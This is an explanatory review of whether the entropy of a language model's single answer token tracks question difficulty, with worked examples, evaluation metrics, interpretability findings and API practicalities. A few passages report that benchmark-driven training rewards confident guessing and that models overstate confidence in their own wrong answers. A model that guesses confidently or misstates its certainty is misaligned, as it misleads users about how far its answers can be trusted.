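# Single-token answer entropy as a measure of question difficulty for language models

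## Answer tokens, entropy and the meanings of difficulty

A large language model takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. If the text is a multiple-choice question with an instruction to reply with only the label of one option, the model assigns a probability to every option. Almost all of the probability may fall on one label, or it may spread over several. Entropy, a quantity from information theory, expresses this spread as a single number. Since 2025, researchers have proposed that number as a measure of how difficult the question is.

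Answer entropy is appealing largely because it is easy to obtain. It takes one short run of a model and no answer key, whereas test developers normally learn how hard a question is by trying it on many people. The medical licensing questions used in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for example, had each been tried on more than 300 medical students. Whether entropy measures difficulty depends on whose difficulty is meant.

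### How a model answers with one token

Language models read and write text as tokens: common words, fragments of rarer words, digits, punctuation marks. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens of thousands or more. At each position in the text the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. A function known as softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results:

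pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and k is the size of the vocabulary. The probabilities are all positive and add up to one.

The answer token is the single token with which a model names its chosen option in a multiple-choice question. One question in Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, asks how nitrogen can pass directly from the atmosphere back to the lithosphere, and offers four options labelled A to D: lightning, cellular respiration, air pollution and condensation. The model is told to give the letter and no explanation, so the letter it writes is the answer token. Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity-aware fine-tuning*, numbered the options instead and instructed the model: "Write down ONLY the NUMBER of the correct answer and nothing else."

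Suppose the logits for A, B, C and D are 4, 2, 1 and 1, and every other token has negligible probability. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and 2.7, which add up to 67.4, so the probabilities are 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. A model that always writes its most probable token answers A. Its top probability is 0.81, and its margin, the gap between the two highest probabilities, is 0.70. The entropy method uses all four probabilities and not the answer key, whereas an ordinary benchmark run keeps only the letter A and compares it with the key.

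### Computing the entropy

For a set of probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the Shannon entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

where ln is the natural logarithm and an option with probability zero contributes nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Some papers use base-2 logarithms and give the result in bits; one bit is 0.693 nats.

| Distribution | Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Entropy in nats |
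|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| The worked example | 0.81, 0.11, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Split between two | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.693 |
| Uniform | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.386 |

In the even split, each of the two options that share the probability contributes 0.5 × 0.693, or 0.347, for a total of 0.693. In the uniform case, each of the four options contributes 0.25 × 1.386, also 0.347, for a total of 1.386, which is the maximum for four options. The maximum for n options is ln n, or 2.303 for ten. An entropy of about 1.4 therefore means that the model has no preference among the answers to a four-option question, but a fair amount of preference if the question has ten options.

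The worked example has almost the same entropy as the even split, although its top probability is 0.81 rather than 0.5. Entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is distributed, including the small amounts on C and D, so it can rank two questions differently from the top probability. The formula doesn't include the correct answer. If the key to the nitrogen question were B, the model would be wrong and its entropy would still be 0.67.

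From here on, answer entropy means the entropy of the model's distribution at the answer token. It has two versions. Full-vocabulary entropy sums over every token in the vocabulary. Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025) used this version in *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers*, as did Goncharov and colleagues. Option entropy uses only the probabilities of the option labels, rescaled to add up to one. The two versions are nearly equal when the model puts almost no probability on other tokens.

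### Four meanings of "difficult"

A question can be difficult for one model, for models in general, for people, or in the opinion of experts. Researchers use the word in all four senses and don't always specify which one they mean.

A question has own-error difficulty if the model whose entropy is measured answers it wrongly. For example, a question that Microsoft's Phi-4 gets wrong is difficult for Phi-4. A researcher needs only an answer key to test this. The difficulty is specific to the model and the prompt, because another model may get the same question right, and so may Phi-4 if the prompt lets it reason in writing first.

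For models in general, the evidence has to come from many of them. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, collected the answers of thousands of models from a public leaderboard and fitted the Rasch model, a standard tool of educational testing. The Rasch model gives every test-taker an ability θ and every question a difficulty β, and sets the chance of a right answer at

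1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and one more unit of ability raises that chance to 73%. *RIDE* (2025) reports the results of 35 models on 2,000 maths questions and distinguishes difficulty for models ("LLM difficulty") from the difficulty that people perceive.

Human difficulty is measured with people instead of models, as either the share of test-takers who answer wrongly or a value on a scale fitted to their answers. It therefore depends on who takes the test. The licensing questions that Li and colleagues studied have a known difficulty for medical students and would have a very different one for the general public.

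Expert ratings need no test-takers. A teacher or question-writer assigns the question a school grade or marks it easy, medium or hard. Some researchers instead use a judge rating, where another language model rates the question. Sychev and colleagues had a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model place each question on a scale from high school to postgraduate.

An example from Kordi and colleagues shows how these kinds of difficulty can differ for the same question. A ball is rolling on the ground, and a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. The options are that it stops, slows down, speeds up in the same direction, or carries on as before. The question comes from ARC, a collection of American school science questions, where its third-grade label suggests that it is easy. Yet the Rasch fit, based on 5,611 models, puts it in the hardest tenth of the collection, and Llama 3 70B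 and Qwen2.5 72B, two fairly large open models, both got it wrong. The grade label also doesn't show how many third-graders would miss it. If one of those models had put nearly all its probability on the wrong option, its answer entropy would have been close to zero, and the question would have counted as easy for that model despite its wrong answer.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. A question about the harm a dam can do to a river has an eighth-grade label but falls in the easiest tenth for models, and it gave neither Llama nor Qwen any trouble. A faulty answer key could produce a mismatch like the rolling ball, but it is unlikely to explain the general pattern, because Kordi and colleagues found no systematic mislabelling when they checked samples from the hardest tenth of each of their question sets. Li and colleagues found the same divergence with real test-takers. Of the licensing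 questions in the hardest third for medical students, 70.4% were answered correctly by more than nine in ten of their 21 models.

Difficulty for one model is harder to separate from difficulty for models in general. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained models to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. They worried that the predictions might reflect only how hard the question was in general, so they compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design and different training data, using trivia questions that exactly one of the two got right. Each model predicted a slightly higher chance of success on the questions it had answered correctly than on those only the other had (0.463 against 0.408 for one model, 0.477 against 0.409 for the other), so the predictions contained a small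 signal specific to each model. These were trained predictors, not entropies, but answer entropy might also reflect only general difficulty.

Most claims for answer entropy concern own-error difficulty, even where the wording is broader. Sychev and colleagues call it "an effective indicator of question difficulty", and Goncharov and colleagues call a model's confidence "a reliable, automatic proxy for question difficulty". In both cases, the supporting figures measure how well entropy separates the questions a model got wrong from those it got right, and do not involve students or teachers. An exception is *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025), which compares entropy with human ratings of maths questions and warns that entropy is not necessarily an accurate sign of difficulty at the level of single tokens.

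*Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* (2026) defines "LLM-oriented difficulty" as the uncertainty a model shows when several answers look similarly plausible. It presents a related score, the entropy of plausibility ratings over candidate answers. Under that definition, an entropy score measures difficulty almost by construction. The claim that entropy measures difficulty becomes empirical only when someone compares the score with an outside criterion such as errors.

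### ROC AUC, Spearman correlation and calibration

The usual statistic for own-error difficulty is ROC AUC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve; some papers write AUROC. The curve itself can be ignored here, because the area has a simple equivalent. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Take a model that has answered six questions:

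| Question | Answer entropy (nats) | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | right |
| 2 | 0.10 | right |
| 3 | 0.40 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.55 | right |
| 5 | 0.70 | right |
| 6 | 1.10 | wrong |

Two wrong answers and four right ones make eight pairs, and a pair is ranked correctly when the wrong answer has the higher entropy. Question 6 has higher entropy than all four right answers, so four pairs are ranked correctly. Question 3 has higher entropy than only questions 1 and 2, which adds two more. Six pairs out of eight give a ROC AUC of 0.75. A tie would count as half a pair. A perfect score has an AUC of 1, and a random score averages 0.5. An AUC well below 0.5 means that right answers tend to have higher entropy than wrong ones.

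The statistic depends only on the order of the entropies, so doubling every entropy in the table would leave it at 0.75. It also requires no cut-off, which is convenient for research but makes the score look slightly better than it is in practice, because anyone who uses the score to flag doubtful answers has to choose a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.5 nats flags three answers in the table, one wrong and two correct, and misses the error on question 3.

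When difficulty is graded or measured on a scale, researchers usually use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same questions and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). When Kordi and colleagues compared the number of reasoning steps in a maths problem with its Rasch difficulty for models, they found a correlation of 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems.

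Calibration is a different property. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with a probability of 0.8 are correct. The expected calibration error measures miscalibration. To compute it, researchers commonly sort answers into ten groups by probability, take the gap in each group between the average probability and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps.

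A badly calibrated model can still rank its answers well. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a model whose top probability is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. The 0.8 is badly calibrated because those answers are never correct, but any threshold between the two values separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. They found a similar pattern in real models when they tested 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The models were consistently overconfident. The more accurate models were no better calibrated than the others, but their top probabilities predicted errors better.

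Training explains part of the overconfidence. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, but that a model trained further on human preferences was poorly calibrated. Dividing that model's logits by 2.5 before the softmax, which flattens the distribution, largely corrected its calibration on three tests.

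Entropy must be converted to a probability of being correct before its calibration can be measured. The claim that answer entropy tracks difficulty is mainly about how entropy ranks questions, so the relevant metrics are ROC AUC and Spearman correlation.

### MMLU-Pro and chain of thought

Much of the direct evidence on answer entropy comes from one benchmark, *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which has 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. The largest subject is mathematics, with 1,351 questions, and the smallest is history, with 381. Most questions (83%) have ten options, and the average is 9.47. One psychology question describes a depressed 66-year-old with rhythmic hand movements and a flattened affect, and asks for the probable diagnosis from a list that includes Huntington's disease and bipolar disorder.

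The core of the collection comes from MMLU, an older benchmark of four-option questions. Wang and colleagues ran eight small open models on it and removed as "too easy" the 5,886 questions, out of 13,937, that more than four models answered correctly. They added science and engineering problems from a website and two existing collections, had GPT-4-Turbo write extra wrong options, and had experts review the results.

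This procedure affects any test of a difficulty score in two ways. First, the filter selected questions by how difficult they were for models, so the benchmark lacks many of the easy questions that a score would most readily identify. Second, the sources of the questions vary by subject. About 93% of the engineering questions came from the website, while all the law, history, philosophy and health questions came from MMLU. A gap between engineering and law may therefore partly reflect this difference in sources.

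Chain of thought, reasoning that the model writes out before it answers, also improves scores on MMLU-Pro. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the strongest model that Wang and colleagues tested, scored 53.5% when it answered directly and 72.6% with chain of thought. On the original MMLU, chain of thought raised GPT-4o's score by only 1.5 points and lowered Llama-3-8B's. Single-token answer entropy is measured on a direct answer, so on MMLU-Pro it reflects the uncertainty of a model performing well below its best.

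### Where the idea came from

Kadavath and colleagues did most of the groundwork in 2022, using Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They found that the larger models gave well-calibrated probabilities to the options of a multiple-choice question when the prompt listed the options and the model could answer with a letter. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out the text of its chosen option. One likely reason is that a letter is a single token, whereas the same answer in words can be phrased in many ways.

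Kadavath and colleagues also tried entropy, but on open questions without options. For each question, they sampled 200 complete answers from a model and estimated the entropy of the answer distribution. On trivia, entropy was lower on average when the model was right. On programming problems, it became a worse predictor of correctness as models grew, because the larger models wrote many different programs that all worked. They concluded that the measure was not robust. This objection doesn't apply when only one label can be correct, so multiple-choice questions suit entropy better than the open questions they tested.

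In March 2025 Sychev and colleagues explicitly tested answer entropy as an indicator of question difficulty. They ran four open models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro and found that entropy predicted a model's errors better in subjects that depend on knowledge, such as biology, than in mathematics. In June 2025 Goncharov and colleagues sorted training questions by the entropy of the answer token and trained models of about 3 billion parameters differently on the high-entropy questions. Both groups trace the measure to Kadavath and colleagues, but the connection is loose because the 2022 work measured the entropy of whole free-form answers rather than of a single token.

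The same five researchers wrote both 2025 papers. The papers' results on different models and question sets support one another but are not independent replications.

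## Why entropy over the options might track difficulty

Suppose a model must pick the capital of Burkina Faso from four African cities. If it learned the answer in training, it should put nearly all its probability on Ouagadougou. If it didn't, it has little basis for favoring any one city, so the probability should spread over several. High entropy would then pick out the questions whose answers the model hasn't learned. Sychev and colleagues hypothesize that entropy is high where the model "lacks the necessary knowledge or reasoning capacity".

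The argument needs three assumptions:

- The option probabilities reflect what the model has stored.
- When the model hasn't stored the answer, the probabilities spread out.
- The questions whose answers this model lacks are the difficult ones, in whichever sense of "difficult" matters.

All three hold in some cases and fail in others. Research on the inner workings of language models is most directly relevant to whether the probabilities reflect stored knowledge.

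### How a model recalls a fact and chooses a label

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a vector (a long list of numbers) for every token in the text and update these vectors in a series of layers. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, has 28 layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from the vectors of earlier tokens to those of later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model computes its logits from the final token's vector.

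*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised account of how a language model recalls facts about Michael Jordan. MLPs combine "Michael" and "Jordan" into one representation of the person and add associated facts, such as his sport and team. An attention head then carries those facts to the end of the text, where the model predicts the next token. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites experiments that altered parts of a model as evidence that the facts are added mainly in the MLPs. However, the location seems to depend on the model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early MLPs matter most in GPT-type models, while early attention layers matter most in Qwen models. According to *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), recent studies have found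 several recall mechanisms whose contributions add up.

In a multiple-choice question, the model also has to convert the fact into an option letter. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) identified "Correct Letter" heads in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. These attention heads attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the correct option and raise that label's probability.

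Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, looked for the layer at which a model selects a letter. They ran the same question twice, reordering the options so that the right answer was A in one run and B in the other. Then they copied the final token's vector at a given layer from the B run into the A run and checked whether the answer changed. In Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, layer 24 was decisive. Later layers mostly raised the probability of the letter the model had already selected.

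They also tested whether models could pick the right letter when the question contained its own answer, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" Many of their models got all or almost all of these right but did much worse on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a set of sentence-completion questions. Those models' errors on the two benchmarks therefore come from the content of the questions rather than from trouble with letters, and the entropy argument depends on this.

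More recently, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained simple classifiers to read the winning option from the internal vectors of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. The classifiers could identify the winner right after the last option. To test whether they were reading its letter or its place in the list, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters but kept the option texts in place. At that early point, the classifiers still found the winning text but not its letter, which became readable only in late layers, close to the answer token. So these models first choose an option by its content and then attach a label to it. The evidence covers two fairly small models and two easy tasks, one of them school science questions.

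For a recall question, the model can retrieve the fact, match it to an option and attach the label in the single pass through its layers that produces the answer token. If the probabilities over the options are still spread out after that pass, a plausible reason is that the model lacks the fact. When a question needs several steps of reasoning, the probabilities can stay spread out even if the model has stored every relevant fact, because a direct answer leaves no room for intermediate results.

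### Stored facts that the probabilities don't show

A model can also fail to express a fact that it has stored. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inside-Out* with about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They then paired right answers with wrong ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. They scored the answers once using only the models' output probabilities, and once using a classifier trained on separate questions to recognise right answers from the models' internal vectors.

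The internal scores ranked the answers better in all three models, by a relative 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B but only 14% for Llama-3-8B. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

These were open questions. Listing the options might draw out some of the hidden facts, but it doesn't seem to draw out all of them. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) found attention heads that often picked the right option in multiple-choice questions more reliably than the model's final output did.

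The labels can also make a question harder to answer. When Wiegreffe and colleagues replaced A, B, C and D with letters such as Q, Z, R and X, some models first favoured the usual letters and switched to the ones in the prompt only in late layers. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) studied models that answer questions about images. With some sets of labels, the relevant attention heads favoured one option more decisively, and accuracy was higher. A model may therefore have high entropy because it matches labels to options poorly. The same question would then be easier for the model with different labels, even though its knowledge had not changed.

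*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identified "entropy neurons" in GPT-2 Small. These neurons change how spread out the output distribution is but have little effect on the relative scores of particular tokens. Part of the entropy may therefore come from a general adjustment of confidence rather than from the facts relevant to the question.

Misleading text in the prompt may make a model answer wrongly, with little rise in entropy, even when it has stored the relevant fact. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) took four-option questions that models from four families all answered correctly, added a passage arguing for a wrong option, and studied the cases in which a model switched to that option. The switch ran mainly through a few attention heads in the middle layers, which copy whichever option they attend to. In Llama 3, the output of the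 most important head formed four separate clusters, one for each option. A successful passage moved the output directly from the right cluster to the wrong one, with no gradual increase in uncertainty. Sun and colleagues analysed internal vectors, not answer entropy, but such an abrupt switch would leave little trace in the entropy.

### What happens when the fact is missing

Birthdays are a good test of whether a model spreads its probability over several answers when it doesn't know the right one, because nothing else about a person helps to predict the date. When Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025).

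Pretraining encourages this kind of spread. The loss on each token in the training text is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Suppose four dates are equally likely as far as the model can tell. If it gives each date 0.25, the loss is 1.386 whichever is right. If it gives one date 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the loss is only 0.03 when the favourite is right, but 4.61 when it isn't, which happens three times out of four. The average loss is then 3.46, well above the 1.386 from spreading the probability evenly. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes the consequence for rare facts, where a perfectly calibrated model may have to give some probability to statements it never saw in training, including false ones.

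Kalai and colleagues point out that developers who optimise for benchmarks after pretraining reward confident guessing, because most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Many models favour certain labels, such as A, which can lower the entropy of a pure guess. A model may also have learned something false. In all these cases, the model lacks the fact and still has low entropy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models gave up to 60% confidence to their own wrong answers, but almost none to the same answers when they came from the user.

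Probability can also spread across options when the model has the knowledge it needs. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) tested models from four families on open questions with varying numbers of right answers. As that number grew, the models became more accurate and less confident. Bigger models lost more confidence because they alternated among more of the right answers. A multiple-choice question with two defensible options could have the same effect, and its high entropy would reflect the wording more than the model's knowledge.

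### Whose difficulty the gaps reveal

When difficulty is measured by a model's own errors, missing knowledge almost automatically makes a question difficult. A model that doesn't know the answer has to guess, and a blind guess is right one time in four with four options and one time in ten with ten. Lucky guesses therefore hide missing knowledge less often on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options, than on older four-option tests.

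Entropy can track human difficulty only if the model and the test-takers lack the same knowledge or skills. They probably do when a fact is obscure, since few models and few people will have come across it. But models also struggle with some questions that people find easy. In the spring of 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered 2 or 3. Two other chatbots also got it wrong, with answers as high as 7. The correct answer is 1, which a child who can spell could work out. Models process tokens rather than letters, which makes spelling questions unusually hard for them. In contrast, most of the licensing questions that troubled students in Li and colleagues' study were easy for models.

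Even when difficulty is defined by a model's own errors, entropy can track it for one model but not for another on the same questions. On the physics questions of MMLU-Pro, Sychev and colleagues measured a ROC AUC of 0.74 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model.

### The ideal case: a calibrated model

It helps to know how well entropy would work if a model's probabilities were exactly right. Suppose the model is calibrated option by option. If one collected all the questions to which it gives the probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the favourite would be right in 70% of them and each of the other options in 10%. The model picks the favourite, so its expected error is 30%. In general,

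expected error = 1 − top probability

and no other way of choosing an answer from those probabilities would do better. The largest pretrained models that Kadavath and colleagues tested came close to this ideal, especially when the prompt included a few solved examples.

Entropy is informative only if the model is more certain about some questions than about others. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee this. A model that gives 0.25 to each of four options on every question is calibrated if the right answers are evenly distributed over the four letters, but its entropy is always 1.386 nats, so its ROC AUC is 0.5.

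A perfectly calibrated model can still have an AUC below 1. If its top probability is 0.9 on 500 questions and 0.5 on another 500, it gets 450 of the first group and 250 of the second right. If entropy is the same within each group and higher in the second, the AUC is 0.74. It is below 1 because the model gets 250 of the uncertain questions right and 50 of the nearly certain ones wrong, as its probabilities imply. An AUC between 0.7 and 0.8 therefore doesn't prove that a model's probabilities are wrong.

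### Fano's inequality with ten options

Entropy and expected error are different functions of the same probabilities. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how far apart they can be. Let e be the expected error of a calibrated model on a question with n options. Then

H ≤ h(e) + e ln(n − 1)

where h(e) = −e ln e − (1 − e) ln(1 − e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e.

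The proof is short, and *Quantum information theory* gives a version of it. Uncertainty about the right option has two parts. The first is whether the favourite is right, which contributes h(e). The second is which of the other n − 1 options is right if the favourite is wrong. That uncertainty is at most ln(n − 1), and the favourite is wrong with probability e, so the second part contributes at most e ln(n − 1). The bound is reached when the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other options.

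Fano's inequality gives the smallest error compatible with a given entropy. The largest error follows from the lowest entropy possible for a given top probability. Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, state that entropy is lowest when as many options as possible share the top probability and one more takes the remainder. The two limits for ten options are as follows.

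| Option entropy (nats) | Smallest expected error | Largest expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 20% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 38% | 76% |
| 2.0 | 60% | 86% |
| 2.303 (maximum) | 90% | 90% |

At an entropy of 1 nat, the smallest error occurs when one option has a probability of 0.783 and the other nine have about 0.024 each. The largest occurs when two options have 0.43 each and a third has 0.14. Both cases have the same entropy, but the model would be wrong more than twice as often in the second.

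The limits that entropy places on a calibrated model's expected error are tight at both ends of the scale and loose in the middle. A model with an entropy of 0.1 nats is almost certainly right, and one close to the maximum is almost guessing. Entropy still ranks two questions correctly by expected error if their entropies are far enough apart. For example, every ten-option question at 2.0 nats has a higher expected error than every one at 1.0.

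Fano's inequality also applies to averages. If a calibrated model's option entropy averages 1.5 nats over a set of ten-option questions, it must get at least 38% of them wrong. The real figure will usually be higher. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) shows that, when all the options are equally likely at the outset, the bound is loose if the error rate varies from one answer to another or if some wrong options are more likely than others. The second condition is normal in a multiple-choice test because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

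Real models also depart furthest from the ideal at the low-entropy end of the table. All four models that Sychev and colleagues tested were overconfident there, and a model that is confidently wrong can far exceed the 2% limit.

### Entropy, top probability, margin and the correct option

If the aim is to predict errors and the model is calibrated, the top probability is the better score, because it gives the expected error directly. In studies of multiple-choice answering it is also the standard measure of confidence, as *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) notes. Plaut and colleagues mention three measures that researchers have long used to find the examples on which a model is uncertain: low top probability, small margin and high entropy. With two options, all three put questions in the same order. With more, they can disagree:

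| Option probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Top probability | Margin | Expected error if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.673 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.940 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.332 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The first two rows show that entropy can get the order wrong even when the model is perfectly calibrated, since the question in the second row has higher entropy but lower expected error. The split used to prove Fano's inequality explains why. In the first row, all of the entropy, 0.673 nats, comes from uncertainty about whether the favourite is right, because there is only one alternative. In the second row, that uncertainty contributes only 0.611 nats, but uncertainty among three equally likely alternatives adds another 0.330.

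The margin measures only the gap in probability between the two leading options. By this measure, the even split in the third row is the hardest of the four questions, although the model is more likely to be wrong on the fourth. The margin can be useful for finding close decisions, which a small change to the prompt might reverse.

Entropy is closer to a count of the options that still have substantial probability. *Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2026) compared changes in entropy from one layer to the next with changes in the number of tokens needed to cover 60% of the probability. The Spearman correlations were 0.74 to 0.88 in four small models. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of options, which is about 2.0 for the first row of the table and 2.6 for the second.

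Top probability and entropy both belong to the Rényi entropies, a family with a parameter α that sets how much the less likely options count. At α = 1 the formula gives the Shannon entropy. As α grows without limit, it becomes −ln(top probability), which ranks questions exactly as the top probability does. Choosing between the two scores therefore means choosing how much weight to give the options that the model didn't pick. A researcher who wants to predict errors has little reason to give them any weight if the model is calibrated. If it isn't, those options might carry extra information, which only a test on real answers can show.

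These scores don't require an answer key, but they can't detect a confident mistake. Suppose a model puts 0.97 on a wrong option and 0.01 on each of the other three, including the right one. Its entropy is 0.17 nats, its top probability is 0.97 and its margin is 0.96, all signs of an easy question. The probability of the correct option, 0.01, shows the mistake, but computing it requires the key.

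For a calibrated model, entropy equals the expected loss, where the loss is −ln p and p is the probability the model gave the right answer. In the first row of the table, the loss is 0.51 if the favourite is right and 0.92 if the alternative is. Weighted by their probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, these average 0.673, which is the entropy. The second row counts as harder by this measure because, although the model is wrong less often there, it has given the right answer a probability of only 0.1 when it is wrong. Entropy can be computed without an answer key. Someone who has a key can compute the actual loss instead of estimating it, but any mistake in the key will then count against the model.

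## How to compute the score

How well answer entropy works can depend heavily on the details of the set-up. Sychev and colleagues measured a ROC AUC of 0.58 for Phi-4 on MMLU-Pro. The same five researchers later measured 0.80 for Phi-4 on the same benchmark (Goncharov and colleagues). For Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, they measured 0.52 in the first paper and 0.75 in the second. Both papers use full-vocabulary entropy and numbered options, so the gap probably comes from a less obvious difference, such as the prompt, the treatment of two-digit labels or the version of the model. Sychev and colleagues describe their Mistral model as the instruction-tuned version in one place and as the base version, which isn't trained to follow instructions, in another.

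### Getting the token probabilities

A model with downloadable weights is the simplest choice, because the software running it can return the logits for the whole vocabulary. It also suits test developers who can't send unreleased questions to an outside company. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, gave this reason for using open models on questions from two American medical licensing exams.

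Commercial providers reveal less. According to *Create chat completion*, a page in OpenAI's API reference, developers can request log probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, though the service sometimes returns fewer. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so a value of −0.21 corresponds to a probability of e^−0.21, or about 0.81.

For OpenAI's newer models, *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the request for log probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none", which makes the model answer without reasoning first. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so answer entropy can't be computed for either.

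Google's guide to log probabilities on its Vertex AI platform, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, includes code that prints each chosen token and its leading alternatives. The reference pages for LangChain, a software library for building on language models, give a range of 1 to 20 alternatives for Gemini. Support seems to have become less consistent with newer releases. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Another post, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API*, describes a newer Google interface that lacks the setting.

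Documentation doesn't always match what a service does, so a short trial should come before any large run. In an OpenAI forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user got errors from GPT-5.2 even with reasoning switched off. Another reported that GPT-5.4 returned the log probability of the token it produced but an empty list of alternatives, so entropy couldn't be computed.

The 20 most likely tokens are usually enough to compute option entropy, even with ten options. A label missing from the list can't be more probable than the last token returned. Full-vocabulary entropy is harder to recover. If the 20 tokens cover 0.99 of the probability and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the missing 0.01 adds 0.046 nats if it all belongs to one token and 0.161 nats if it is spread evenly over the rest. On an easy question, the difference between these two values may exceed the entropy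 of the 20 known tokens.

When a provider returns no probabilities, they can be estimated by sampling. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, drew 100 answers per question from GPT-3.5-Turbo and used each option's share of the answers as its probability. This costs 100 times as much as drawing one answer, and it is imprecise for unlikely options. An option with a true probability of 0.01 never appears in 37% of such sets of 100 answers.

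### Asking for a bare label

The prompt should make the model write the label first. Goncharov and colleagues put the instruction to write only the number both before the question and after the options. Xiong and colleagues told each model that it was a medical examinee and asked it to "Reply with the single letter of the correct option and nothing else."

Explicitly restricting the answer to a single letter is important. When Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024, *Look at the Text*) asked models to choose an option without this restriction, the models tended to repeat the option's text instead of its letter.

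Once the prompt contains that restriction, the exact wording may matter less. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2024), in *Can Model Uncertainty Function as a Proxy for Multiple-Choice Question Item Difficulty?*, tried two wordings on 451 three-option questions from a biopsychology course. Three of their four open models gave much the same results with both. For Mistral 7B, one wording gave slightly stronger correlations with student answers. The test is limited because the two wordings were similar, but anyone with a new model can repeat the comparison on a few hundred questions.

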